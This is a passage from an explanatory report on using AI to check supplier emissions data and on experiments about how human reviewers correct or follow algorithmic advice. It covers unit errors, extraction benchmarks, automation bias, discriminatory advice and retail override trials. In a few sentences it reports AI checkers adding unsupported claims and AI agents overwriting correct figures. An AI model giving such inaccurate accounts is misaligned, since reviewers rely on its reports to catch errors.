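| Reading the draft | "Emissions rose by 4%" with the rest of the page | Passes the error |
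| Supplier against last year | 200,000 tonnes with 200 | Catches it, unless the supplier is new or made the same mistake last year |
| Emissions per euro, on €2 million of purchases | 100 kilograms with a normal 0.1 | Catches it, even for a new supplier |
| Unit in the source document | "kg" with "tonnes" | Catches it |
| Auditor's random sample of 25 suppliers | Selected figures with their documents | Misses this supplier in almost 99% of samples |
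| Auditor's review of the 25 largest suppliers | Selected figures with their documents | Selects it, and catches it if she checks the unit |

The last row is certain in this example, because at most 24 other suppliers could each account for 200,000 tonnes of a 5-million-tonne total. The check on emissions per euro is probably the most useful for the effort it takes, because it needs only data the buyer already has and software can run it on every supplier.

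The mistake is much easier to notice when the buyer is small. If the buyer's true total were 50,000 tonnes, the mistake would raise it to about 250,000, and anyone who remembered last year's figure would notice. In a very large company, the same mistake is too small a share of the total to stand out. If someone corrects it the following year without restating the old figure, the company will appear to have cut its emissions by nearly 4%.

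The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a supplier accounts for 200,000 tonnes of the buyer's emissions, but the software reads its tonnes as kilograms and records 200. The buyer's total falls by 4%, which makes the company look better, and the supplier drops out of the 25 that the auditor examines. Checking against the supplier's figure from last year would still catch the mistake, as would a lower limit on emissions per euro, but an upper limit alone would not.

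Language models have trouble with units. *ESGBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about sustainability reports, found that environmental figures in tables were prone to errors in formatting, unit conversion and scale words such as "thousand". Questions about governance and strategy were easier because the answers were often short factual phrases. Confusing "tCO₂e" (tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent) with "ktCO₂e" (thousands of tonnes) changes an emissions figure by a factor of 1,000.

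### How accurately AI reads sustainability data

Zheng and colleagues avoid some of these errors by using the language model only to find the pages that contain emissions data and reconstruct the tables. Fixed rules then read the numbers, convert the units and check each value against the source text. This is sensible because a program can convert kilograms to tonnes the same way every time, although the result will still be wrong if the unit label is wrong.

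The system scored 0.98 out of 1 on the F1 measure in the team's own test, which used reports unlike those used to develop it. F1 falls when software misses values or reports values that are not there. The extracted figure matched the reference exactly in 93% of cases. At that rate, a reviewer of a report with 100 emissions figures would have about seven to correct and would not know in advance which ones were wrong.

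Forster and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, searching the reports of Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 indicators in each year from 2014 to 2023. Their software made about 2.9 million searches and returned about 848,000 numerical values. They compared these with 212,713 values from Refinitiv, a commercial data provider, and with 210 that experts had extracted from the reports by hand.

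The software's values agreed strongly with both sources, explaining 91% of the variation in Refinitiv's figures and 93% in the experts' (adjusted *R*² of 0.91 and 0.93). These percentages do not measure how many values were right. Adjusted *R*² can stay high when most figures are close but a few are badly wrong, and those large errors are the ones a reviewer cares about.

They also used a measure that is easier to interpret, dividing the software's average error on each indicator by the range covered by the middle half of the experts' values. The result was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37). If the middle half of companies had between 10% and 30% women in top management, an error of that size would be about four percentage points. A related measure that gives large errors more weight was 0.39, which suggests that a small number of big mistakes account for much of the error.

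Reviewers should also check missing values. The software returned a number in only 29% of its searches, often because the company had not disclosed the indicator, but extraction can also fail when the wording is ambiguous. If an AI tool finds no water figure in a report, the reviewer should search the report for one before asking the plant to supply it.

*Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (Schmoll and Jatowt, 2025) tested language models on 190 corporate reports using the EU Taxonomy, the EU's classification of environmentally sustainable business activities. The models had moderate success at identifying a company's activities. When given no worked examples, they failed comprehensively, in the paper's words, at predicting the related financial figures. A short description of the company often produced better results than the full report.

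The models' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were right. This adds to the case against sending reviewers only the outputs with low confidence scores.

All of this concerns published reports, which companies have already edited and often put into labelled tables. Supplier questionnaires are messier, so accuracy on them is probably lower. But Forster and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o by default, both models from 2024. Newer models may well read tables better, though they still can't read a unit that the supplier left out.

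### An experiment with readers of sustainability reports

People who use accurate software do not necessarily reach better answers. In *Processing GHG emissions disclosures* (2025), Victor Wagner of LMU Munich describes a field experiment on this question. The experiment randomly assigns participants to one of four groups. Half of the participants get an AI tool that searches the reports and answers questions from the passages it finds. Separately, half read reports for 2022 and half read reports for 2024, after the EU's reporting directive had introduced a standard format. Wagner chose reports with the same information in both years, so they should differ only in presentation.

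Each participant compares four companies in each of two industries. They have up to 30 minutes per industry to read the reports, use the tool if they have it, and record figures and notes. They then use only what they wrote down to answer five multiple-choice questions on topics such as total emissions, emissions intensity and climate targets. Wagner measures how long they take to extract the information and how many questions they answer correctly. Participants who find the information easier to process would take less time or answer more questions correctly.

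The public registration, last updated in July 2025, contains the design but no results. The planned sample is more than 120 participants. With about 60 people in each comparison group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation but could miss a small benefit from the AI tool.

The experiment's results will apply more to investors than to companies preparing a report, because participants read finished reports and have no access to the invoices or supplier files behind them. If a company had mistakenly published 200,000 tonnes instead of 200, a participant who copied the wrong figure would presumably be marked correct. The comparison of formats is the useful part for a reviewer. If standard tables save readers time or reduce their mistakes, a buyer has a reason to try a standard format with its suppliers, for instance by giving them a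 form that specifies the unit.

### AI as a second checker

Companies can also use AI to check reports that people have written. The best argument for this is that software can compare every number in a long document with every other number, which few people have the patience to do. The preprint of a published review, *AI and Data Analytics in Sustainable Financial Reporting and ESG Disclosure* (2026), contains inconsistencies that such a check could find, though each passage reads well on its own. It gives the annual growth of its field as 91.9% in one passage and 110.2% in another. Its counts of one article in 2020 and 26 in 2025 work out to 91.9%. It also puts the number of journals that published its 45 articles at 26 in one place and 36 in another.

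A checker of this kind can save a lot of time even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a report makes 1,000 checkable statements, of which ten are wrong, and checking each one takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 250 hours. If the AI raises 58 queries, eight of them justified, a person can check those in under 15 hours. Two errors remain among the other 942 statements, which nobody should treat as verified.

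The counterargument is that the checker can add its own errors. *ESG-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, distinguishes answers that add unsupported claims from failures to answer when the evidence is in the report. A reviewer may notice the gap left by an omission, but an invented claim fills that gap and is harder to spot. Reviewers of a Deloitte Australia report missed its invented references in much the same way.

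Zheng and colleagues also found that when they let several AI agents discuss the figures freely, the agents repeatedly overwrote correct values. The final system therefore lets the agents share their work and check each other's results, but not hold open-ended conversations.

This is a good reason to let an AI checker flag figures but not change the report. If it flags the 200,000 tonnes, it should show the reviewer the supplier's file and last year's figure so she can ask the supplier about it. If the checker replaces the number with a more plausible one, it may fix this error, but it could equally erase a real jump in emissions at a supplier that had opened a new factory.

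None of these tests compares the errors that AI checkers and experienced reviewers find in the same ESG report, so the case for AI checking rests on extraction accuracy and on reasoning like that above. Reviews of the field are often more confident. *AI and Data Analytics in Sustainable Financial Reporting and ESG Disclosure* concludes that AI is turning sustainability reporting into a "data-driven and verifiable transparency system", but the most cited of the 45 articles it reviews is a conceptual framework. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing ESG Disclosure Quality in Accounting* is more careful and finds limited causal evidence that readers think reports are better when companies use AI.

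The usual advice is to have specialists review every AI draft, as PwC Singapore does, but the effect of this on accuracy has also not been measured. In the closest experiment, Brune and Hinsberger showed 96 people in Germany sustainability reports with different levels of AI involvement. Participants found reports created by people and AI together as credible as those written by people alone, and human editing of the AI's text was crucial to this.

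That result concerns trust, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. If an editor improves the wording but doesn't correct the 200,000-tonne figure, readers may be more likely to believe it than if they had seen the raw draft. To find out whether its reviewers improve accuracy, a company would have to check the same draft against the source documents before and after review and count the factual errors each time.

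## Laboratory experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

Laboratory researchers can count a reviewer's mistakes more easily than a company can, because they choose the cases and know the right answers. In the standard design, some people decide alone and others decide after seeing AI advice, some of which is wrong. The researchers also record how well the AI does on its own.

Suppose a researcher gives a reviewer 100 supplier files. The software is right about 80 of them, and the reviewer alone would be right about 70. With the software's advice, she overrides 10 of its 20 wrong recommendations and 6 of its 80 right ones. Together they get 84 files right, which is better than either would do alone. If she overrides 16 of the right recommendations instead of 6, they get only 74. A company that compared only her results with and without the software would see an improvement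 from 70 to 74, even though the software alone would get 80.

A study therefore has to report how often people follow wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and whether the pair beats the better of the two. With *p*, *d* and *s* as in the earlier cost calculation (the software's error rate, the share of errors the reviewer corrects and the share of right recommendations she overturns), the pair beats the software when

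**p · d > (1 − p) · s**

This is the earlier rule for the case where reviews cost nothing and both kinds of mistake cause equal losses. It assumes that each file has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. If the software is right 80% of the time, review reduces errors only when *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, is more than four times *s*, the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides. If the software is right 95% of the time, *d* must be more than 19 times *s*. A reviewer who catches half of that software's errors must therefore override fewer than about 2.6% of its correct recommendations.

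### The average effect of combining people and AI

The best starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone, by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points. But people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance.

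The loss came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, where *g* was −0.27. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, *g* was +0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Approving or rejecting a supplier exclusion is a choice between fixed options. Writing an ESG report with a language model is a creation task, but a head of sustainability who can only approve the finished draft or send it back is also making a choice. The better result for creation tasks may therefore not apply to her.

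Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people using the AI 69%. People's changes to the AI's answers therefore introduced four more errors per 100 answers than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

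A buying company can't tell which case it is in without testing its reviewers and its software separately. An experienced buyer who knows the cattle trade may resemble the bird spotters when judging whether a farm could have raised the animals it sold, but be closer to the people guessing at hotel reviews when judging from a satellite image whether trees are coffee or forest.

The experiments predate most of the models that companies now use. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, giving a person the final say should reduce accuracy more often than it did in these experiments. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular checkpoint will perform. Researchers may have chosen tasks that differ from those in companies.

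### Automation bias in a flight simulator

A lower score for the combination doesn't show whether people trusted the AI too much or too little. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied excessive trust in automation for NASA, the US space agency. Her final report, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

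In supplier screening, a reviewer makes a commission error by suspending a supplier that the software wrongly flagged, and an omission error by overlooking a violation because the software did not flag it.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

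The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The figures in the second and third rows are derived from the published averages.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

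The right information was on the same screen throughout, but students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed almost none.

Still, the aid did more good than harm, because it was right on the other 88 events. At these rates, it would have stopped helping if it had been wrong on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. This estimate is rough, because students would probably have trusted a worse aid less, and because the group without the aid got a perfect score on the last six events partly as a result of the scoring, since it received no instructions to follow.

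Students with the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when Skitka had set it to 94%. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. A company that surveys its reviewers about whether they trust the software may therefore learn little about whether they check it.

These participants were students taking part for course credit, and they had to fly while they checked. But professionals make the same kind of mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong computer advice significantly lowered radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms at every level of experience, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. In some research on pilots, however, the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors.

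### Whether responsibility makes reviewers check

The evidence offers less support than one might expect for countering automation bias by telling reviewers that they are responsible, partly because people who are told this do not always feel responsible. A sign-off takes this approach by putting a name on the decision.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* that participants who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to the bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked the automation more often.

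The researchers could not randomly assign how accountable pilots felt, so the results don't establish that a company should make its reviewers feel accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, whatever anyone tells her before the flight.

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, ran a similar experiment on personnel selection, which resembles supplier selection more than flying does. They gave 93 people, nine in ten of them students, a dashboard that ranked ten job applicants. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five, then did the same for a second job. For each job, the researchers had placed two applicants too high in the dashboard's ranking and one too low. Participants could notice these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

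Before starting, a third of the participants read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to justify it. Another third read a warning that the system could make errors. The rest read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked.

In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no detailed pages, and all of those selections contained errors. In the rest, participants who divided their views about evenly among the applicants chose better than those who concentrated on a few. The top-ranked applicant got the most attention and was the most viewed 36 times in the first task and 20 times in the second. An even spread would have made each applicant the most viewed about nine times.

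Some of that attention is reasonable, since a person looking for the best five would start at the top. The link between searching evenly and choosing well may also exist partly because diligent participants searched evenly and would have chosen well anyway. Opening the overview pages was associated with better choices, but reading applicants' full chats with a chatbot was not.

Neither message changed the link between how evenly people searched and how well they chose. This does not show that responsibility makes no difference, because Malin and colleagues tested whether the messages made searching evenly more or less valuable, not simply whether they improved decisions. The warning about errors did have some effect on how people worked, since those who had read it opened more detailed pages.

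The result is therefore compatible with the older studies. In the pilot study, too, imposed responsibility had little effect, and the benefit appeared only among people who reported feeling responsible. The groups in the hiring experiment were also small, at about 31 people each, which makes it hard to detect whether one factor changes the relationship between two others.

Malin and colleagues offer another explanation. Earlier research suggests that people do better when they have to account for how they decided, but not when they have to account for how the decision turned out. A purchasing manager who knows she will get into trouble over a bad supplier may just become anxious, whereas one who knows she will be asked which documents she opened has a reason to open them.

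Accountability can also lead people to make worse decisions. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) cites research in which this happened because people were anticipating what a third party would want. A sustainability manager might keep the software's emissions estimate because she expects the auditor to prefer it, even though she has a better figure from the supplier. Managers may make this worse, since they tend to blame the user of a very accurate system for bad outcomes even when the user was right to trust it.

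### When the advice is discriminatory

So far, a wrong recommendation has meant one that is factually incorrect. But software can be accurate on average and still treat people unfairly. For example, a supplier risk score might mark down every factory in one country, including those with clean records.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in AI-supported decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

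The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained models to predict these results and paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality. Some professionals worked without AI.

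The professionals followed the generic and the fair AI equally often, even though the researchers had told them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they had on average favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they disfavoured women and Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer showed a gender preference but still favoured Germans.

Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

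This seems to be the opposite of the flight simulator result, where people followed most of the wrong instructions. The tasks may explain some of the difference. The students in the simulator were busy flying and could follow an instruction by pressing a button. The professionals had no other task and had strong opinions about what makes a good applicant. In follow-up interviews, they said they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software.

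More important for a checkpoint, both experiments found that people were bad at telling good advice from bad. The professionals overrode a lot of advice, but no more when it was discriminatory than when it was fair, so their *d* and *s*, as defined earlier, were about equal for fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concludes in a summary that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. By ignoring so much advice, the professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic AI's preference for men, but they reduced the effect of the fair AI's advice in the same way.

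In a US experiment, people's choices matched the AI's advice more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked participants to pick three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. The names and club memberships on the CVs signalled race, and the AI's advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Participants' choices tended to reflect the bias. When candidates were equally qualified, following the advice did not mean choosing a less qualified candidate, so participants had little reason to resist it. A buyer choosing among several suppliers that all meet its requirements would be in much the same position.

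### Recruiters who can search beyond the AI's list

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from 58,765 real vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. This was not a laboratory study. For each vacancy, the system offered recruiters a list of 100 candidates. They could use the list and then search the database themselves, or only search. They did not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

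The researchers divided a woman's chance of being chosen from the database by a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
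| – of these, candidates picked from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters made the AI's list more balanced, but most of the improvement over ordinary searching came from candidates they later found on their own. The meat buyer's reviewer sees only flagged suppliers, so they cannot search for others.

The advantage of using the list may be smaller than it looks, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, partly by industry and difficulty. The AI's own recommendations for those vacancies were already a little more balanced, at 0.710, so some of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may come from the kind of job. Kaya and Bogers also measured balance between men and women, not whether the recruiters contacted the right people. A buyer could contact suppliers from every region in equal proportion and still choose bad ones.

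### Remedies that researchers have tried

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to keep people from relying too much on an AI's answer: making them commit to their own answer first, making them wait for the AI's, and showing the AI's only on request. The 199 participants tended to accept wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. However, they disliked the designs and gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

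If the buyer in the earlier example made its reviewer wait 30 seconds before approving each of its 585 flags, this would add only about five hours in total. But she wouldn't learn who owns the land by waiting, and she could spend the time on something other than the review.

An independent judgement takes the reviewer much longer because she has to work through every file. At 20 minutes each, 585 files would take 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

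Hiding the recommendation is also difficult at this checkpoint, because even without seeing the score of 87, the reviewer knows that the software has flagged every supplier in her queue. The buyer could mix in unflagged suppliers, but unless it added a lot of them, she would rightly assume that most files were flagged. A more practical approach is to ask her questions that the flag does not answer. Before she sees the score, she could record whether the farm belongs to the supplier, whether it sold cattle to the company this year, and whether there was a permit for the clearing.

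Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI did together. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

An average effect of zero can include explanations that help and others that hurt. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task, and when people have a reason to check them. By that test, "high deforestation risk in the region" is a poor explanation because a reviewer would have to redo the whole assessment to verify it. "Clearing on 14 March at these coordinates, no permit on file" is a good one because the reviewer can look up the permit.

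Displayed confidence can only help if it is accurate, which it was not in Schmoll and Jatowt's tests on sustainability reports.

Two other ideas have less evidence. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations with groups such as races, according to HRD. The test takes only a few minutes, but it addresses prejudice, and there is no reason to expect it to help reviewers catch a misread unit. Malin and colleagues recommend, but did not test, showing candidates in random order instead of ranking them, so that people spread their attention more evenly. This would be easy with a shortlist of ten suppliers, but a reviewer with 585 flags needs them in some order of urgency.

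A company can also split the work on each case between the software and the reviewer, as Tan and colleagues did with research papers. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this promising, but only three of the 106 experiments they analyzed tested a division of work fixed in advance. The average effect in those three was a *g* of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large benefit.

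### How far this applies to a supplier exclusion

None of these experiments had a purchasing manager review a real exclusion. She would have some advantages over the participants, but other differences would make her job harder than theirs.

Real stakes might make the reviewer more careful than a student working for course credit, but they could also make her approve flags more readily. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about five euros each, while a wrongful suspension in the earlier example costs €50,000, though mostly to the supplier. If she rejects a correct flag and a newspaper later finds forced labour at the factory, her name is on the override, whereas the company may never find out that she approved a false one. A laboratory experiment that pays people for correct answers would not detect this pressure to approve.

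How often a reviewer encounters errors depends on whether she is checking flags or clearances. The flight simulator's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100. In the example with 10,000 suppliers, about 85 in 100 flags were false, so a reviewer who investigated a few properly would soon learn to be suspicious. Only about one in 1,000 of the suppliers that the software cleared was a violator, and a reviewer would probably stop looking closely well before she reached one. This is hard to test directly because a participant would have to make 20,000 decisions to encounter 20 errors. Experiments with frequent errors are therefore likely to overstate how many a reviewer would catch among clearances.

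Participants worked for about an hour in the flight simulator experiment and less than half an hour in the hiring experiment, whereas a reviewer may do the same job for years. She could get better at recognising typical false flags, but her skill could also fade, and to improve she needs to hear how her decisions turned out. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no such feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A buyer also lacks this feedback, because a suspended supplier usually disappears from the buyer's records.

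A supply chain reviewer has an important advantage over the participants in most experiments, who saw only what was on the screen. She can telephone the supplier, ask for a permit or send someone to the farm.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flagged students at risk of dropping out, and then met the students. In these meetings, advisers could learn things that the software's data did not include, such as money trouble or a change of career plans. Using records of 5,269 meetings, the researchers checked whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. If so, the advisers were probably using something they had learned in conversation. On this basis, about two in three of their actions plausibly drew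 on such knowledge.

This does not prove that the knowledge made the advice better. Schechtman and colleagues stress that their test is necessary but not sufficient for showing expertise. In a randomised trial, the advising programme as a whole raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points, but it also included specially trained advisers and regular reviews of students' study plans. None of the other ten institutions in the trial had significant benefits.

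A supplier also has more reason than a student to mislead the person asking. Even so, a reviewer who calls the farmer can get a planting record or a land title that the software didn't have. She can then correct a false flag without being better than the software at reading satellite images. If the company gives her two minutes per file, she doesn't have time to call and has to judge only from what is on the screen, as the participants in the experiments did.

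## Company experiments on overriding algorithms

Two field experiments in car-parts retail reached opposite results on whether merchants' overrides of algorithms raise profit. The merchants decide which parts each store stocks and, unlike most participants in laboratory studies, can call a supplier to ask what is selling. Their employer can later check whether the answer helped, because it knows how much money each part made.

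### Two experiments in spare-parts retail

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on an experiment at a US retailer whose software recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular stores. The software forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

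For 12 months, the retailer ignored some of these overrides at random. For each part, it followed the software in 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%. The trial involved more than 30,000 parts, and the main analysis used the 4,397 that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores. The researchers compared the same part across stores, so differences between parts could not distort the result.

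On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Stock in this trade sits on the shelf for about a year, and the retailer estimates that holding a part costs 25% of its purchase price. A merchant who keeps a $40 alternator belt "just in case" therefore spends $10 to hold a part that may not sell.

The exception was new products, where overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had little sales history for these products, but merchants could learn about them from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships buy its replacement parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see which parts are failing years before the retailer does. Merchants told the researchers that they discussed these failures with suppliers all the time. But most parts in the trial were mature or declining, and the merchants lost money on those.

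In the second experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain adjusted demand forecasts instead of stocking decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared products whose forecasts went straight into the chain's inventory algorithm with products whose forecasts merchants could adjust first. The adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

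| | Overriding removals (2020) | Adjusting forecasts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The recommendation to remove a part from a store | The demand forecast that the inventory algorithm used |
| Main sample | 4,397 parts across 2,815 stores | 17,476 products, 24 merchants, 96 suppliers |
| Average effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants helped | New products | New products, high-margin products and, more than elsewhere, products from large suppliers |
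| Where merchants hurt | Mature and declining products | Some low-margin products |

The 4.92% gain came from a small part of the product range. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"* ranks the products by the previous year's gross margin and divides them into ten equal groups. Merchants significantly raised profit in the top three groups and lowered it in the third and fourth from the bottom. The top 10% of products accounted for 66% of the net gain and the top 30% for 107%, which exceeds 100% because mistakes on less profitable products cancelled some of the gain.

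If the chain had let merchants adjust only the top 30% and automated the rest, it might have earned slightly more for much less work. It would have to test this on new data, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same results that suggested the gain. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins, so they were not saving their effort for the products that mattered.

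### How an adjustment can make a forecast worse

A merchant can know something useful and still damage the forecast. Let *ε* be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *η* be the merchant's adjustment. The error that remains is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

**var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 · cov(ε, η)**

Every set of adjustments adds its own variance, var(*η*). It reduces the total only if the covariance is negative, which means that the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The covariance must also be large enough to pay for the added variance:

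**cov(ε, η) < −½ · var(η)**

Suppose the software forecasts ten brake discs too many in one case and ten too few in another, so the error variance is 100. If a merchant lowers the first forecast by eight and raises the second by eight, the size of the changes adds 64 to the variance and the covariance term subtracts 160, which leaves 4. Changes of the same size in random directions would raise the variance to 164 on average.

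In the forecast experiment, the adjustments added a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065. Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives a net reduction of about 1,768, so Kesavan and colleagues conclude that the merchants' private information outweighed the noise they introduced.

Adjustments raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the improvement in forecast accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. One possible reason is that the usual accuracy measure counts ten units too many and ten too few as equally bad, whereas a shop may lose far more by running out of a high-margin part than by storing an extra one. A company that judges its reviewers only by accuracy can miss such differences in profit.

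### Whether the point of intervention explains the difference

One possible conclusion is that people should correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its outputs alone. This could plausibly work because people and algorithms have different information. For example, a merchant who hears from Bosch that a new sensor keeps failing knows something about demand for that sensor everywhere, but little about whether the shop in Tucson needs three of them. If she raises the forecast, the algorithm can combine her information with local car registrations, whereas if she overrules its decision to remove the sensor from a shop, her judgement replaces the local calculation. George Mason University's account of the first experiment suggested a similar division, in which merchants choose the products and the algorithm allocates them to stores.

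But the two experiments also covered different products. The first included only parts that the software had flagged as poor performers, while most of the gain in the second came from the best earners. If the flagged parts resembled the less profitable products in the second experiment, merchants would have added little to them whether they overrode the final decision or adjusted the forecast. Results within each experiment support this explanation, because merchants who overrode final decisions did well on new products and merchants who adjusted forecasts did badly on some low-margin ones. The point of intervention alone therefore does not determine the result.

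The overrides also differed in direction. In the first experiment, merchants could only keep something the software had marked for removal, while in the second they could raise or lower a forecast. The two percentages also have different bases, so the gap of more than ten points does not measure the benefit of moving the checkpoint.

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) gives some independent support to the idea that it matters how people and software are combined. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, the researchers tested several ways to combine a planner's judgement with a forecast. Their own method, in which the algorithm learns over repeated rounds how much weight to give each, was more accurate than letting planners adjust the forecast. It was also more accurate than using planners' judgement as an input to the model, so that approach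 doesn't guarantee the best result either. They measured accuracy but not profit.

### An inventory game with three forms of control

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept the cases constant and varied what the person could do. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a product in a web-based game built on sales data from the fashion retailer H&M. Each was to play three games, each with a different, randomly assigned form of control. Some did not finish, leaving 187 completed games.

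In the first form of control, the participant saw an order recommended by a standard inventory formula and then chose how much to order. In the second, the participant also saw a language model's recommended order and the reasons for it. The model's input included the formula's recommendation. In the third, the language model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. The second and third forms correspond to output review and periodic guidance in the earlier list of placements.

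The researchers scored each game by a normalised reward. They took the profit from sales, subtracted the cost of holding unsold stock and divided the result by the profit from a perfect game, in which the player meets all demand and never has anything left over:

**normalised reward = max(profit ÷ (margin per unit × total demand), 0)**

If customers want 100 blazers over the whole game and each earns €10, the most a player can make is €1,000. A player who sells 70 and spends €166 on storage makes €534, for a score of 0.534. Losses count as zero so that one very bad game does not dominate the average. Nobody could be expected to score 1, because that would require knowing demand in advance.

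| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, with the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with periodic human guidance | 0.464 |
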